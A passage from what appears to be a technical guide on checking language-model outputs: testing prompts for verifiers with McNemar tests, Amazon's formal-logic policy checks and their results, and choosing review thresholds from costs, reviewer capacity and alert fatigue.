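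A yes/no question about a fact is thus fairly robust to rewording on average, but particular cases can still be sensitive. The 10-to-37-point swings that Kim and colleagues found in wrongly flagged references also came from a yes/no kind of task. Nobody can tell in advance which model and task will be sensitive, so the tests of each candidate prompt should include at least one rewording that keeps its meaning.

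*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated. Two older, small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. The median was lower, at 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because most pairs gave stable verdicts while a few split almost evenly. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary work may produce fewer reversals. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

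Order matters when a verifier compares two texts. One of Yagubyan's models preferred the answer shown first in 21 of the 29 pairs. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) offers a design for testing order and wording together. Each model judges every item under three versions of the criteria (standard, strict and evidence-first) in both orders, giving six verdicts per item. When a verifier checks one statement at a time, the order of its permitted labels could still matter, so Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled theirs.

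Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, the vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. That many runs is expensive for routine checking, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Comparing prompts on the same cases

Every candidate prompt should run on the same labelled cases, because a prompt tested on easy cases will look good. Sensitivity and specificity should be compared separately, because accuracy is misleading when errors are rare or very common. One of Asgari and colleagues' model-written lists scored 89% accuracy on a set where 90% of items are flawed, even though it passed only 6% of correct reports.

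Suppose a verifier judges the same 300 labelled statements, 100 wrong and 200 correct, once with prompt A and once with prompt B. It is right on 258 (86%) with A and 246 (82%) with B. Its verdicts differ between the two prompts on 24 statements.

| Statements on which the prompts differ (invented example) | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 2 | 5 |
| Correct statements | 16 | 1 |
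| All | 18 | 6 |

The 276 statements on which both prompts are right or both are wrong don't help to choose between them. If the prompts were equally accurate, each of the other 24 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. An exact McNemar test calculates how often 24 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6:

p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

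Here C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 24. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of 300 would give a p-value of about 0.18, because that calculation ignores that both prompts were run on the same statements.

The test shows that A is right more often than B on this set, which has far more errors than live work. A wrongly flags 15 fewer correct statements than B but misses 3 more of the wrong ones, so it may just flag less readily. Applying the test to each row separately gives p below 0.001 for the correct statements and 0.45 for the wrong ones. A's advantage in specificity is therefore well supported, but its sensitivity could be lower than B's, equal or slightly higher. In the invented month of 10,000 statements, the measured differences would mean about 710 fewer false alarms and 15 more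 missed errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

Someone should also read the 24 statements. Some of the labels may be wrong. If most of the 16 false alarms concern one clause of a policy, adding a sentence to prompt B might fix it. Such a cluster would also make the p-value too small, since the test assumes the cases are independent.

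The same approach can compare models, with the experts' agreement with each other as a baseline. *PRBench* (2025) had three models and two experts grade answers to the same 101 tasks. The average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Since the top two were nearly equal, the team chose o4-mini, which cost less. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for speed, because advice is hard to use if it arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient.

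### Why the best of many prompts disappoints

The prompt that scores best out of twenty is probably good, but luck has probably also raised its score. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true sensitivity of 0.70, and the team measures each on 100 wrong statements. Chance alone would typically move each result up or down by about 4.6 percentage points. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, the best result would average about 0.78. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of cases.

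The same problem affects the p-value. Among twenty comparisons between equally good prompts, about one will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For twenty comparisons the limit becomes 0.0025, so the p-value of 0.023 from the example would no longer count as strong evidence.

The winning prompt therefore needs a test on the held-back cases. *Agreement Without Alignment* extracted the human labels for its final test only after the plan was fixed and sealed. The final test should include the prompt currently in use, to show whether the improvement holds. The improvement need not reach statistical significance again. If the final set were half the size and split 9 to 3, the same ratio as before, p would be 0.15. The sensitivity and specificity from the final test, with their margins, are the figures to plan with.

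### Fixing the prompt, model and threshold together

The final test measures one combination of prompt, model version and threshold. Asgari and colleagues gave three Claude models the same 1-to-5 scale and passed only reports that scored 5. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%, because the models differed in how readily they gave the top score. Changing the threshold had just as strong an effect within one model. Sonnet passed 96% of reports with a missing finding at a threshold of 3, 58% at 4 and none at 5.

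Korom and colleagues see it as an advantage that AI Consult can run on any model. The software would still work after a switch, but the new model might apply a different threshold between yellow and red. Concrete yes/no questions reduce this risk. With the handwritten list, all three of Asgari and colleagues' models passed at least 96% of correct reports. All three came from one vendor, though, so switching vendors could have a larger effect.

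Less visible settings belong in the same record. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports having to raise one model's output limit because its reasoning used up the space and cut off the answer. It also reports replacing another model for returning badly formatted answers, a fault later traced to the service that carried the requests. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model was less consistent when reached through agent software than when called directly. The final test should therefore use the same software and settings as the live system, with a dated model version where the vendor offers one. Storing a version number for the whole combination with each verdict lets the team trace a later change in the flag rate to the edit or update that caused it.

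## Setting up checkers that translate text into formal logic

A checker based on formal logic stores its rules as formulas that an expert can read in advance. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, applies them the same way every time, whereas a prompted verifier interprets its instructions anew on each run. Language models still have to translate each question and answer into the vocabulary of the formulas, and most of the setup work goes into making that translation reliable. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock Guardrails service, are a well-documented example.

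### From a leave policy to a verdict

The customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn its sentences into variables and if-then rules. For parental leave, AWS gives this rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The rule means that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible. Each variable also has a plain-language description, which helps the models match it to what people write.

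Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time, has worked at the company for 18 months and wants parental leave, and the chatbot says she is eligible. Several language models independently translate the exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). The solver then tests the claim against the rule. Both of the rule's conditions hold, so the claim must be true and the result is VALID.

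*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the Amazon researchers' account of the method, defines the results introduced earlier more exactly. Given the rules and premises, a VALID claim must be true, an INVALID claim must be false, and a SATISFIABLE claim could be either. IMPOSSIBLE still means a contradiction. The table applies these definitions to the parental-leave rule, first alone and then with a second rule that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible.

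| Employee's situation and chatbot's answer | AWS's rule alone | With "only" rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months; "eligible" | VALID | VALID |
| Full-time, 18 months; "not eligible" | INVALID | INVALID |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned; "eligible" | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| Full-time, 3 months; "eligible" | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
| Full-time, exactly 12 months; "eligible" | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
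| Both full-time and part-time; "eligible" | IMPOSSIBLE | IMPOSSIBLE |

In the fourth row, the solver can't prove that an employee with three months of service is ineligible, because AWS's rule makes some employees eligible without excluding anyone else. Most people would read the same sentence in a staff handbook as excluding everyone else. If that is the intended meaning, the policy needs the second rule. Without it, the checker will never return INVALID for an answer that grants leave too early. The result in the fifth row depends on the words "more than". Elsewhere, AWS describes a similar policy as covering employees with "1+ year" of service, which would include someone with exactly 12 months.

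When the result is SATISFIABLE, the solver gives one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Bayless and colleagues describe a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says she doesn't have enough money. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but buying discounted credits would bring it down to about $35.34. The solver found the scenario with credits, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer when they judged it directly.

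According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software has to turn each result into a pass, a flag or a request for more information. SATISFIABLE is the hardest result to assign to one of these, because the answer may be merely incomplete or, as in the fourth row, wrong in a way the rules can't show.

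### When an input is missing

A checker can reach a verdict with incomplete information if every possible value of the missing input leads to the same conclusion. Yin shows this with the Alvarado score, which adds up points for eight signs of appendicitis. When information about some of the signs is missing, the program returns the range of scores that are still possible. For one fictional patient the range was 3 to 8, which is indeterminate, so the program did not support a language model's confident diagnosis. For another the range was 7 to 9, and because even a score of 7 is high-risk, the missing neutrophil count didn't matter.

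The score flagged the same three overconfident diagnoses as Yin's simpler handwritten rule, so the study does not show that the score detects more errors. But it gives a clearer reason for each flag and avoids requests for tests whose results couldn't change the verdict.

The same reasoning applies to parental leave. If an employee writes in October that she started "the year before last", she has about 21 to 33 months of service, and any value in that range satisfies the rule. If she started "last year", the range is about 9 to 21 months, and the checker needs her start date because some of those values fail the rule.

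### Agreement between translations as a threshold

If a model enters the wrong number of months, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong number. To reduce this risk, the service compares translations from several models. A reading's confidence score is the share of translations that support it, and the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS if the score is below the confidence threshold.

Amazon's experiments used three models, so a reading could only score 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 sends more cases to "ambiguous" because a reading shared by only two models no longer passes. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect, since both require all three models to agree.

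Lowering the threshold may not prevent an ambiguous overall result. AWS says that the service adds an ambiguous finding whenever any translation falls below the threshold, and that the overall result is the worst finding, with ambiguity ranked worst. Taken literally, this means that a two-to-one split still gives an ambiguous overall result at a threshold of 0.5. To benefit from the lower threshold, the customer's software would have to read the individual findings.

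The score measures agreement among the models, so a misreading they all share scores 1.0. Suppose a policy counts only continuous service, and an employee who returned four months ago after a long break writes that she has worked there for "18 months altogether". If every model enters 18, the solver will confirm her eligibility at any threshold. A threshold of 0.9 also doesn't mean that 90% of verdicts are right. Limiting the error rate requires a different method that escalates cases under a statistical guarantee.

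AWS advises customers who see too many ambiguous results to improve the variable descriptions before lowering the threshold. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert two years into 24 months. AWS's improved description specifies complete months of continuous employment and includes instructions to convert years to months and use 0 for new hires. Better descriptions remove a cause of disagreement, whereas a lower threshold accepts more of the disputed readings. Near-duplicate variables, such as tenureMonths and monthsOfService, cause similar problems, so keeping only one is best.

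A later version of the Amazon paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, provides some evidence for this advice. The researchers had a language model rewrite rejected answers using the checker's feedback. Within five rounds, 83% of INVALID answers and 69% of SATISFIABLE ones became VALID, but only 25% of ambiguous ones did. They found that revising the policy worked better for the ambiguous answers.

Another way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the method identifies the step that probably failed. A match is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, since a model can lose the same detail each time.

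### What a VALID result leaves out

In the earlier fake doctor's note example, the student's claim can pass because the translation keeps the note but drops "fake". AWS expects the service to list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, so a reviewer who checks for untranslated content could catch the omission. It is safest for the customer's software to send any VALID result with untranslated content to an expert. The software should check for that content directly, because the documented order for choosing the overall result doesn't include NO_TRANSLATIONS, the finding that reports it.

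The solver also assumes that the premises are true. In the parental-leave example, VALID means that the employee is eligible if she is full-time and has worked there for 18 months. Checking those facts against her personnel record is a separate task. The service ignores text unrelated to the policy, so an answer can be marked VALID for what it says about leave and still be wrong about something else.

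### How often the verdicts are right

An and colleagues tested the checker on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, of which 377 were correct and 186 were not. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. Their main measure, soundness, is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

They wanted soundness of at least 99%, and measured separately how many correct answers the checker approved.

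| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Two of three models agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| All three agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% | 92.7% |

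If every result except VALID counts as a flag, the strictest setting has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 15%. It approved 179 of the 1,689 answers, so coverage would be about 11% if an expert reviewed the rest. At the same rates, in the invented month of 10,000 statements, it would approve about 1,420 of the 9,500 correct statements and 9 of the 500 wrong ones. A single translation would approve about 2,660 correct statements and 24 wrong ones. The two extra translations would prevent about 15 wrong approvals but leave about 1,240 more correct statements unapproved.

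A checker can achieve high soundness by approving very few answers. One that never approved anything would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report the share of correct answers approved. For example, discarding 73% of Claude's approvals at random would leave about 169 right and 13 wrong, giving a soundness of 99.2% with as many correct answers approved as at the checker's strictest setting. Of the answers each method approved, 94.4% were right for the checker and 92.7% for Claude, a difference that could be due to chance. The checker clearly adds an explanation, because each definite verdict comes with the rules behind it and a proof that a third party can rerun.

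Amazon advertises "up to 99% provable accuracy" for its checker, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* (2024), a third party's notes on the product. The benchmark result is 99.4% *soundness*. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42% at the same setting, because the checker did not approve most of the correct answers.

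The benchmark results may overstate or understate how well the checker would work in practice. The researchers created most of the wrong answers mechanically, by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory ones, and errors in real chatbot answers may be harder to catch. But no expert had corrected the extracted rules, and correcting them might improve the results.

A rejected answer can be rewritten using the checker's feedback instead of going straight to an expert. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. But these were the checker's own verdicts, and each rewrite gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On the benchmark, after up to ten rewrites, the checker had approved answers to 1 of 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable. The other methods tested in the same way approved answers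 to 9 to 14 of them.

### Deciding which rules to formalise

Some rules lose their meaning when translated into formulas. Code can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but deciding whether the conflict was *material* takes judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell the two kinds of rule apart. Four models labelled 832 conditions from six sources by whether a fixed procedure could settle them.

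The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Llama 3.1 classified 145 of those 231 conditions as mechanically checkable, while GPT-4o classified only 41 that way.

Accepting only unanimous labels worked well on this regulatory text. When all four models labeled a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but they found only 21% of the checkable conditions this way. On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, 67% of the conditions were checkable, and unanimous labels were right only 83% of the time. The models tended to make the same mistake on these rules. For example, a rule about the field customer_consent_logged looks mechanical to check, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check confirms only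 what the agent reported.

More detailed instructions made the models unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions that had divided them, but they were right about only 58% of them. Calling all 71 checkable would have been right for 75%. These accuracy figures are uncertain because most of the reference labels came from a language model. The low agreement between models doesn't depend on those labels, and it recurred on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. An expert should therefore decide which rules to formalise, and leave words such as "material" or "reasonable" for someone to judge.

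In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describe a system that helps a sworn expert in Germany write damage reports on medical devices. Before a language model drafts a section, logical rules check that the required information is present. One rule accepts either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category with a description of the damage and the party involved. After drafting, the software compares the text with the source, using pattern matching for dates and identifiers and similarity of meaning for ordinary sentences.

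In 100 test runs per component, the logical rules caught every missing requirement. Pattern matching caught 83% of false dates, numbers and identifiers, and comparing meanings caught 72% of false statements. Comparing two dates is easy, so the patterns probably failed to find many of the 17% of false values that were missed. As with Amazon's checker, the formal step is exact, but it depends on a less reliable step that turns text into data.

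The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. Total working time was 30% lower with the system, but final review took twice as long. These figures come from one expert and six reports, so they are only a rough guide to what other users might see.

### What an expert must sign off

An expert should sign off on the rules first. AWS's fidelity report links each rule to the sentences it came from, so an expert with no training in logic can compare the two. The report also scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document. The service generates these scores automatically, so the expert should still make the comparison when the scores are high. For each rule, the expert should ask whether "if" means "only if", what happens exactly at the limit, and whether an exception appears elsewhere in the document. A rule with no "if" part also needs care. If the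 extracted policy just states that the employee is eligible, the checker will return IMPOSSIBLE whenever someone mentions not being eligible.

An and colleagues tried this kind of review on Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later sections make exceptions, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. The extracted rules included the general ban and the exception but did not connect them, so the checker labelled a correct answer about denied boarding IMPOSSIBLE. The policy also offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but is unclear about whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, because software cannot reliably determine what the airline intended.

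The review took several hours. It raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test included only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test cases while revising the rules, holding back only about a third.

The expert must also approve the description of each variable. It should state the unit, the words employees use, and how to treat borderline cases, such as whether service before a break counts. The expert should also check that the categories don't exclude real people. AWS gives the example of a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher. If one variable allows only one of those values, the policy produces a contradiction when applied to that customer. Using a separate true-or-false variable for each status avoids the problem.

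Finally, the expert must sign off on the tests. Scenarios that the solver generates from the rules show whether the rules permit something they shouldn't, such as leave after three months. Realistic questions and answers also test the translation. Their expected results should come from the source document, because results copied from the extracted rules would repeat any mistakes in those rules.

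Some of these tests must be withheld from automatic refinement. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a tool that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. Passing those tests afterwards shows that the tool worked, but is weak evidence that the policy is right. For example, if the only test of a short-service employee uses three months of service, a rule that wrongly sets the limit at six months would pass. A withheld test using nine months would expose the mistake.

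A second tool rewrites variable descriptions and types to reduce ambiguous translations. The expert should reread its changes, because the models' translations may now agree on a meaning that the policy doesn't have. There is reason to expect this because, as noted earlier, clarifying a rubric without labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

Once the held-back tests pass, the customer can save the policy as a numbered, uneditable version and connect the live checker to it. The sign-off should name the version and the confidence threshold, because changing either can change the verdicts.

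## Choosing a threshold from costs and reviewing capacity

The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does, how much a review costs, and how many reviews the experts can do well. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the verifier performs at each threshold, but they aren't enough to choose one.

### The cost rule for calibrated scores

Suppose the error score is calibrated, so an item's score p is the probability that it is wrong. Let L be the loss from a missed error, c the cost of a review, and h the chance that a reviewing expert catches the error. If the verifier passes the item, the expected loss is p × L. If it flags the item, the organisation pays for the review and still suffers the loss when the item is wrong and the expert misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − h) × L. Flagging is cheaper when

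p × h × L > c

The best threshold is therefore c / (h × L). The simplest unit of cost is one review, so c = 1. If a missed error does as much harm as 100 reviews cost (L = 100), and experts catch 80% of the errors in flagged items (h = 0.8), the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.0125. The verifier should therefore flag an item with a 2% chance of being wrong, even though 49 of every 50 such flags will be false alarms.

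*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule without h, in which the best threshold for a calibrated score is the cost of acting divided by the loss from failing to act. Its cost model comes from a 1922 paper on weather warnings and assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. A reviewer who misses some errors prevents only part of the loss, which raises the threshold. If experts catch only 20% of some subtle kind of error, the threshold for that kind is 0.05, four times as high.

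The cost of a review should include any delay and the damage done when an expert mistakenly changes a correct statement. The loss should include only harm that no later check would prevent.

A threshold of 0.5, a common default, is right only if h × L equals 2. If h is 0.8, a missed error would then cost only as much as two and a half reviews. Choosing a threshold by accuracy makes the same assumption. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, this would amount to treating erectile dysfunction from unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death. Yet accuracy was the most common measure for this kind of classifier at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

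### Comparing settings when scores are not calibrated

Many error scores are not probabilities, so an organisation can't apply the rule to them directly. If it has a labelled reference set, it can instead count what each change of setting would add. The table shows these counts for the month of 10,000 statements, with experts catching 80% of flagged errors.

| Change of setting (invented example) | Extra reviews | Extra errors flagged | Extra errors caught | Reviews per extra error caught |
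|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing → high threshold | 635 | 350 | 280 | 2.3 |
| High threshold → low threshold | 1,715 | 100 | 80 | 21 |
| Low threshold → flag everything | 7,650 | 50 | 40 | 191 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one takes about 17 reviews for each extra error flagged, or 21 for each extra error caught. If catching an error is worth 100 reviews, the low threshold is the best of these settings. Flagging everything would take 191 reviews for each further error caught, which is too many.

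The low threshold averages 6.5 reviews per error caught, but this is the wrong figure for judging the threshold because it includes the 350 errors that the high threshold would have flagged anyway.

These counts are only as reliable as the labels they come from. In the sampling plan described earlier, experts label 400 statements from the band between the thresholds and find about 23 errors. With so few errors, moving to the low threshold could take anywhere from about 15 to 35 reviews per extra error caught. This uncertainty doesn't affect the choice here, because 100 is well above that range.

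The same calculation can compare verifiers, here using the rates that Kim and colleagues measured and a batch of 10,000 references, 200 of them false. Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 585 references, including 95 of the false ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 1,690, including 181. Gemini has higher precision (16% against 11%), but Opus finds 86 more false references for about 1,105 more reviews, or about 13 reviews for each additional false reference. A conference should prefer Opus if it has enough reviewers and is willing to check 13 more references to find one more false one.

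### Putting a number on a missed error

Experts may find it easier to express L as a number of reviews than as an amount of money. Whoever sets the threshold can show them a real error from the reference set and ask, "How many statements would you check to prevent one error like this?" It helps to convert the answer into time. If a review takes three minutes, an answer of 100 means five hours of expert time to prevent one error.

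*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller procedure, based on how banks manage the risks of their financial models. The first step is to list the legal, financial, reputational and other risks of each use. The people responsible then choose between hypothetical trade-offs, and an analyst fits a curve to their answers to estimate how averse they are to errors. The researchers also mention questionnaires but warn of their limitations, and leave the exact method open.

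They then turn this tolerance into an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. But a limit on one kind of error ignores the reviewing work needed to meet it. In the running example, letting at most 5% of wrong statements pass would require a threshold below the low one, whether that took 3,000 or 9,000 reviews a month. Whoever sets such a limit should see how many reviews it requires before approving it.

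When experts disagree about L, the first step is to check whether the disagreement affects the choice of threshold. Answers ranging from 30 to 150 reviews all lead to the low threshold, because they lie between the break-even points of 21 and 191. Answers ranging from 10 to 50 fall on both sides of 21, so they lead to different thresholds. In that case, the experts may be imagining different consequences, which a discussion could reveal. If they agree on the consequences but still value them differently, someone with authority over the work has to decide.

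Medical guidelines have for years differed on how high a patient's estimated risk of breast cancer should be before doctors prescribe the drug tamoxifen to prevent it. They set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. At a risk of 1.66%, doctors would treat about 60 patients for each one expected to develop cancer, and at 3% about 33.

Flores and colleagues compared four risk models across this whole range instead of at one threshold. The ordinary Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. They used a version that ignores differences between predictions outside the range. One model, adjusted during training for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four but did best within the range. Likewise, a verifier with the best overall score may be the wrong choice for the thresholds an organisation would consider.

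Some harms are hard to quantify. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, says that the gains and losses from medical decisions are usually unknown and impossible to measure. But the threshold depends only on the ratio between them, and often only on whether that ratio is above or below a break-even point. Experts who refuse to put a value on a wrongly denied benefit may still agree that preventing one wrongful denial justifies 21 reviews.

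If they won't accept any price, the organisation can require review of every item where that harm is possible, or set the threshold to meet a guaranteed error rate, as the next section explains. Neither option fully avoids the trade-off, because reviews take time from other checks.

### ROC curves and net benefit

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every setting of a verifier at once, by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate. In the invented example, it starts at (0, 0), where the verifier flags nothing, and passes through (0.03, 0.70) at the high threshold and (0.20, 0.90) at the low one. It ends at (1, 1), where the verifier flags everything. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the slope of the curve is greater than

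(1 − base rate) / base rate × c / (h × L − c)

The second fraction divides the one review wasted by a false alarm by the value of flagging a wrong item. With L at 100 and h at 0.8, that value is 80 − 1 = 79 reviews, so at a 5% base rate the required slope is 19 × 1/79 = 0.24. The slope between the high and low thresholds is 0.20 / 0.17, or about 1.2, which justifies lowering the threshold. The slope from the low threshold to flagging everything is 0.125, which is too small to justify going that far.

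The best setting can also change with the base rate, because the required slope depends on it. If only 1% of statements are wrong, the required slope rises to 99/79, or about 1.25, and the high threshold becomes slightly better than the low one. With a calibrated score, the threshold would stay at 0.0125, but the score would need recalibrating, because an item that looks as suspicious as before would now be less likely to be wrong.

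The area under the ROC curve is a common summary of how well a verifier ranks items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It doesn't help with choosing a threshold, because it averages over all settings, including ones that nobody would use.

Net benefit puts the costs into the measure itself:

net benefit = [wrong items flagged − correct items flagged × t / (1 − t)] / all items

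The threshold probability from the cost rule, c / (h × L), is t. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the formula gives one class a weight of 1 and the other a weight of t / (1 − t). When t is 0.0125, the second weight is 1/79, the same ratio as before. The table gives the net benefit for 10,000 statements, before dividing by the number of items. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of 0.

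| Loss from a missed error (invented example) | t | High threshold | Low threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 0.125 | 309 | 179 | −857 |
| 100 reviews | 0.0125 | 346 | 426 | 380 |
| 300 reviews | 0.0042 | 349 | 442 | 460 |

A decision curve plots these values against t, usually with lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing. Those two lines are worth including. For example, when missing an error is as bad as doing 100 reviews, flagging everything is better than using the high threshold, and comparing only the two thresholds would not show this.

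Each row should be read separately, because averaging down a column would mix units. Flagging a wrong item is worth 7 reviews in the first row and 79 in the second. Flores and colleagues object to averaging a decision curve for the same reason, so they use their version of the Brier score when the threshold is uncertain.

A model that ranks cases well may still provide little net benefit. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning models for cardiac surgery, notes that poor calibration reduces net benefit and that few studies in the field calculate it. In a large comparison that did calculate it, machine learning had a modest advantage over an established risk score.

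### When experts cannot review every flag

The low threshold produces 2,350 flags a month, which is too many if the experts can review only 1,000 items. Using it anyway would reduce the number of errors they catch. If they took the flags in order of arrival, they would see about 191 of the 450 flagged errors and catch 153, compared with 280 at the high threshold.

When reviewing time is fixed, it should go to the items most worth reviewing. If all errors are equally serious and all reviews take equally long, reviewers with time for 1,000 items should check the 1,000 with the highest scores. In the invented example, these are the 635 items above the high threshold and 365 from the band below it. Even if the scores within that band ranked items no better than chance, the 365 would contain about 21 errors, and reviewers would catch about 297 in total.

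Items arrive throughout the month, so nobody can rank them all before reviewing begins. The organisation can instead set the threshold at the score that would recently have produced slightly fewer than 1,000 flags a month, which leaves some room for busier months.

With a fixed reviewing budget, the useful comparison between verifiers is how many errors each one puts among its 1,000 highest scores. Two verifiers with the same area under the ROC curve can differ on this. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* simulates the benefit of using predictions of hospital readmission to allocate a limited preventive service, and warns that the area under the curve can be a misleading guide to a model's value.

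The reviewing budget may also be too small. If a missed error costs as much as 100 reviews, the average review in the band between the thresholds prevents 0.058 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.7 reviews' worth of harm, so hiring another reviewer would pay for itself several times over. An organisation that could hire but doesn't is acting as if a missed error cost less than 21 reviews, and should reconsider either its estimate of L or its budget.

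### The arithmetic of alert fatigue

Even experts with time to check every flag may become less careful when most flags are false alarms. Suppose they catch 80% of flagged errors at the high threshold but only 50% at the low one, where four out of five flags are false. They then catch 350 × 0.8 = 280 errors at the high threshold and 450 × 0.5 = 225 at the low one. At the low threshold, they catch 50 of the 100 newly flagged errors, but 105 fewer of the 350 that were already flagged at the high threshold.

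The drop to 50% is an assumption, and a smaller drop might be tolerable. The low threshold catches more errors as long as h stays above 280 / 450, or 0.62. If a missed error is as bad as 100 extra reviews, h has to stay above 0.66 for the low threshold to be worth the additional reviewing.

The basic cost rule misses this effect because it treats each review as independent of the rest. If every extra flag lowers h by a small amount d, it also reduces the catch among all the errors already flagged. With E for the number of those errors, the rule becomes

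p × h × L > c + d × E × L

Suppose h falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.5 over the 1,715 extra flags, so d is about 0.000175. Starting from the high threshold, the added term is 0.000175 × 350 × 100, or 6.1 reviews. The first extra flag therefore counts as 7.1 reviews instead of 1, and the threshold probability rises from 1.25% to about 9%. Only 5.8% of the items between the two thresholds are wrong, so most of them would no longer be worth flagging.

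An organisation can measure h, the share of flagged errors that experts catch, by mixing a few known errors into the flags at each threshold and counting how many the experts find. Without this measurement, it can't tell whether a lower threshold prevents more errors or just creates more work.

### Separate thresholds by severity

Using a single value of L treats all errors as equally serious, when they can differ greatly. Suppose L is 1,000 reviews for a missed dose error, 100 for a wrong date and 1 for a misspelled ward name. With h at 0.8, the thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0125 and 1.25. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a misspelling is never worth a review, even when the verifier assigns it a probability of 1.

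If an item could contain several kinds of error, the rule adds up their expected losses:

h × (p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …) > c

This requires a score for each kind of error. A verifier with only one overall score can still apply a lower threshold to statements that mention a dose, and a prompted verifier's severity definitions can distinguish between kinds of error. When reviewing time is short, the experts should rank items by the loss a review prevents per unit of cost, p × h × L / c, and start with the highest.

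Deciding that some errors don't matter can change which verifier is best. In one of the HALLMARK test sets, 27% of the false references cite a real work with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. When Kim and colleagues ranked 20 configurations and counted these references as errors, a two-stage system came first. It uses a lookup tool and passes the references the tool can't settle to a language model with database access. When they counted flags on these references as false accusations, the lookup tool used without the language model came first. It had flagged 60% of them, while the two-stage system had flagged 99%.

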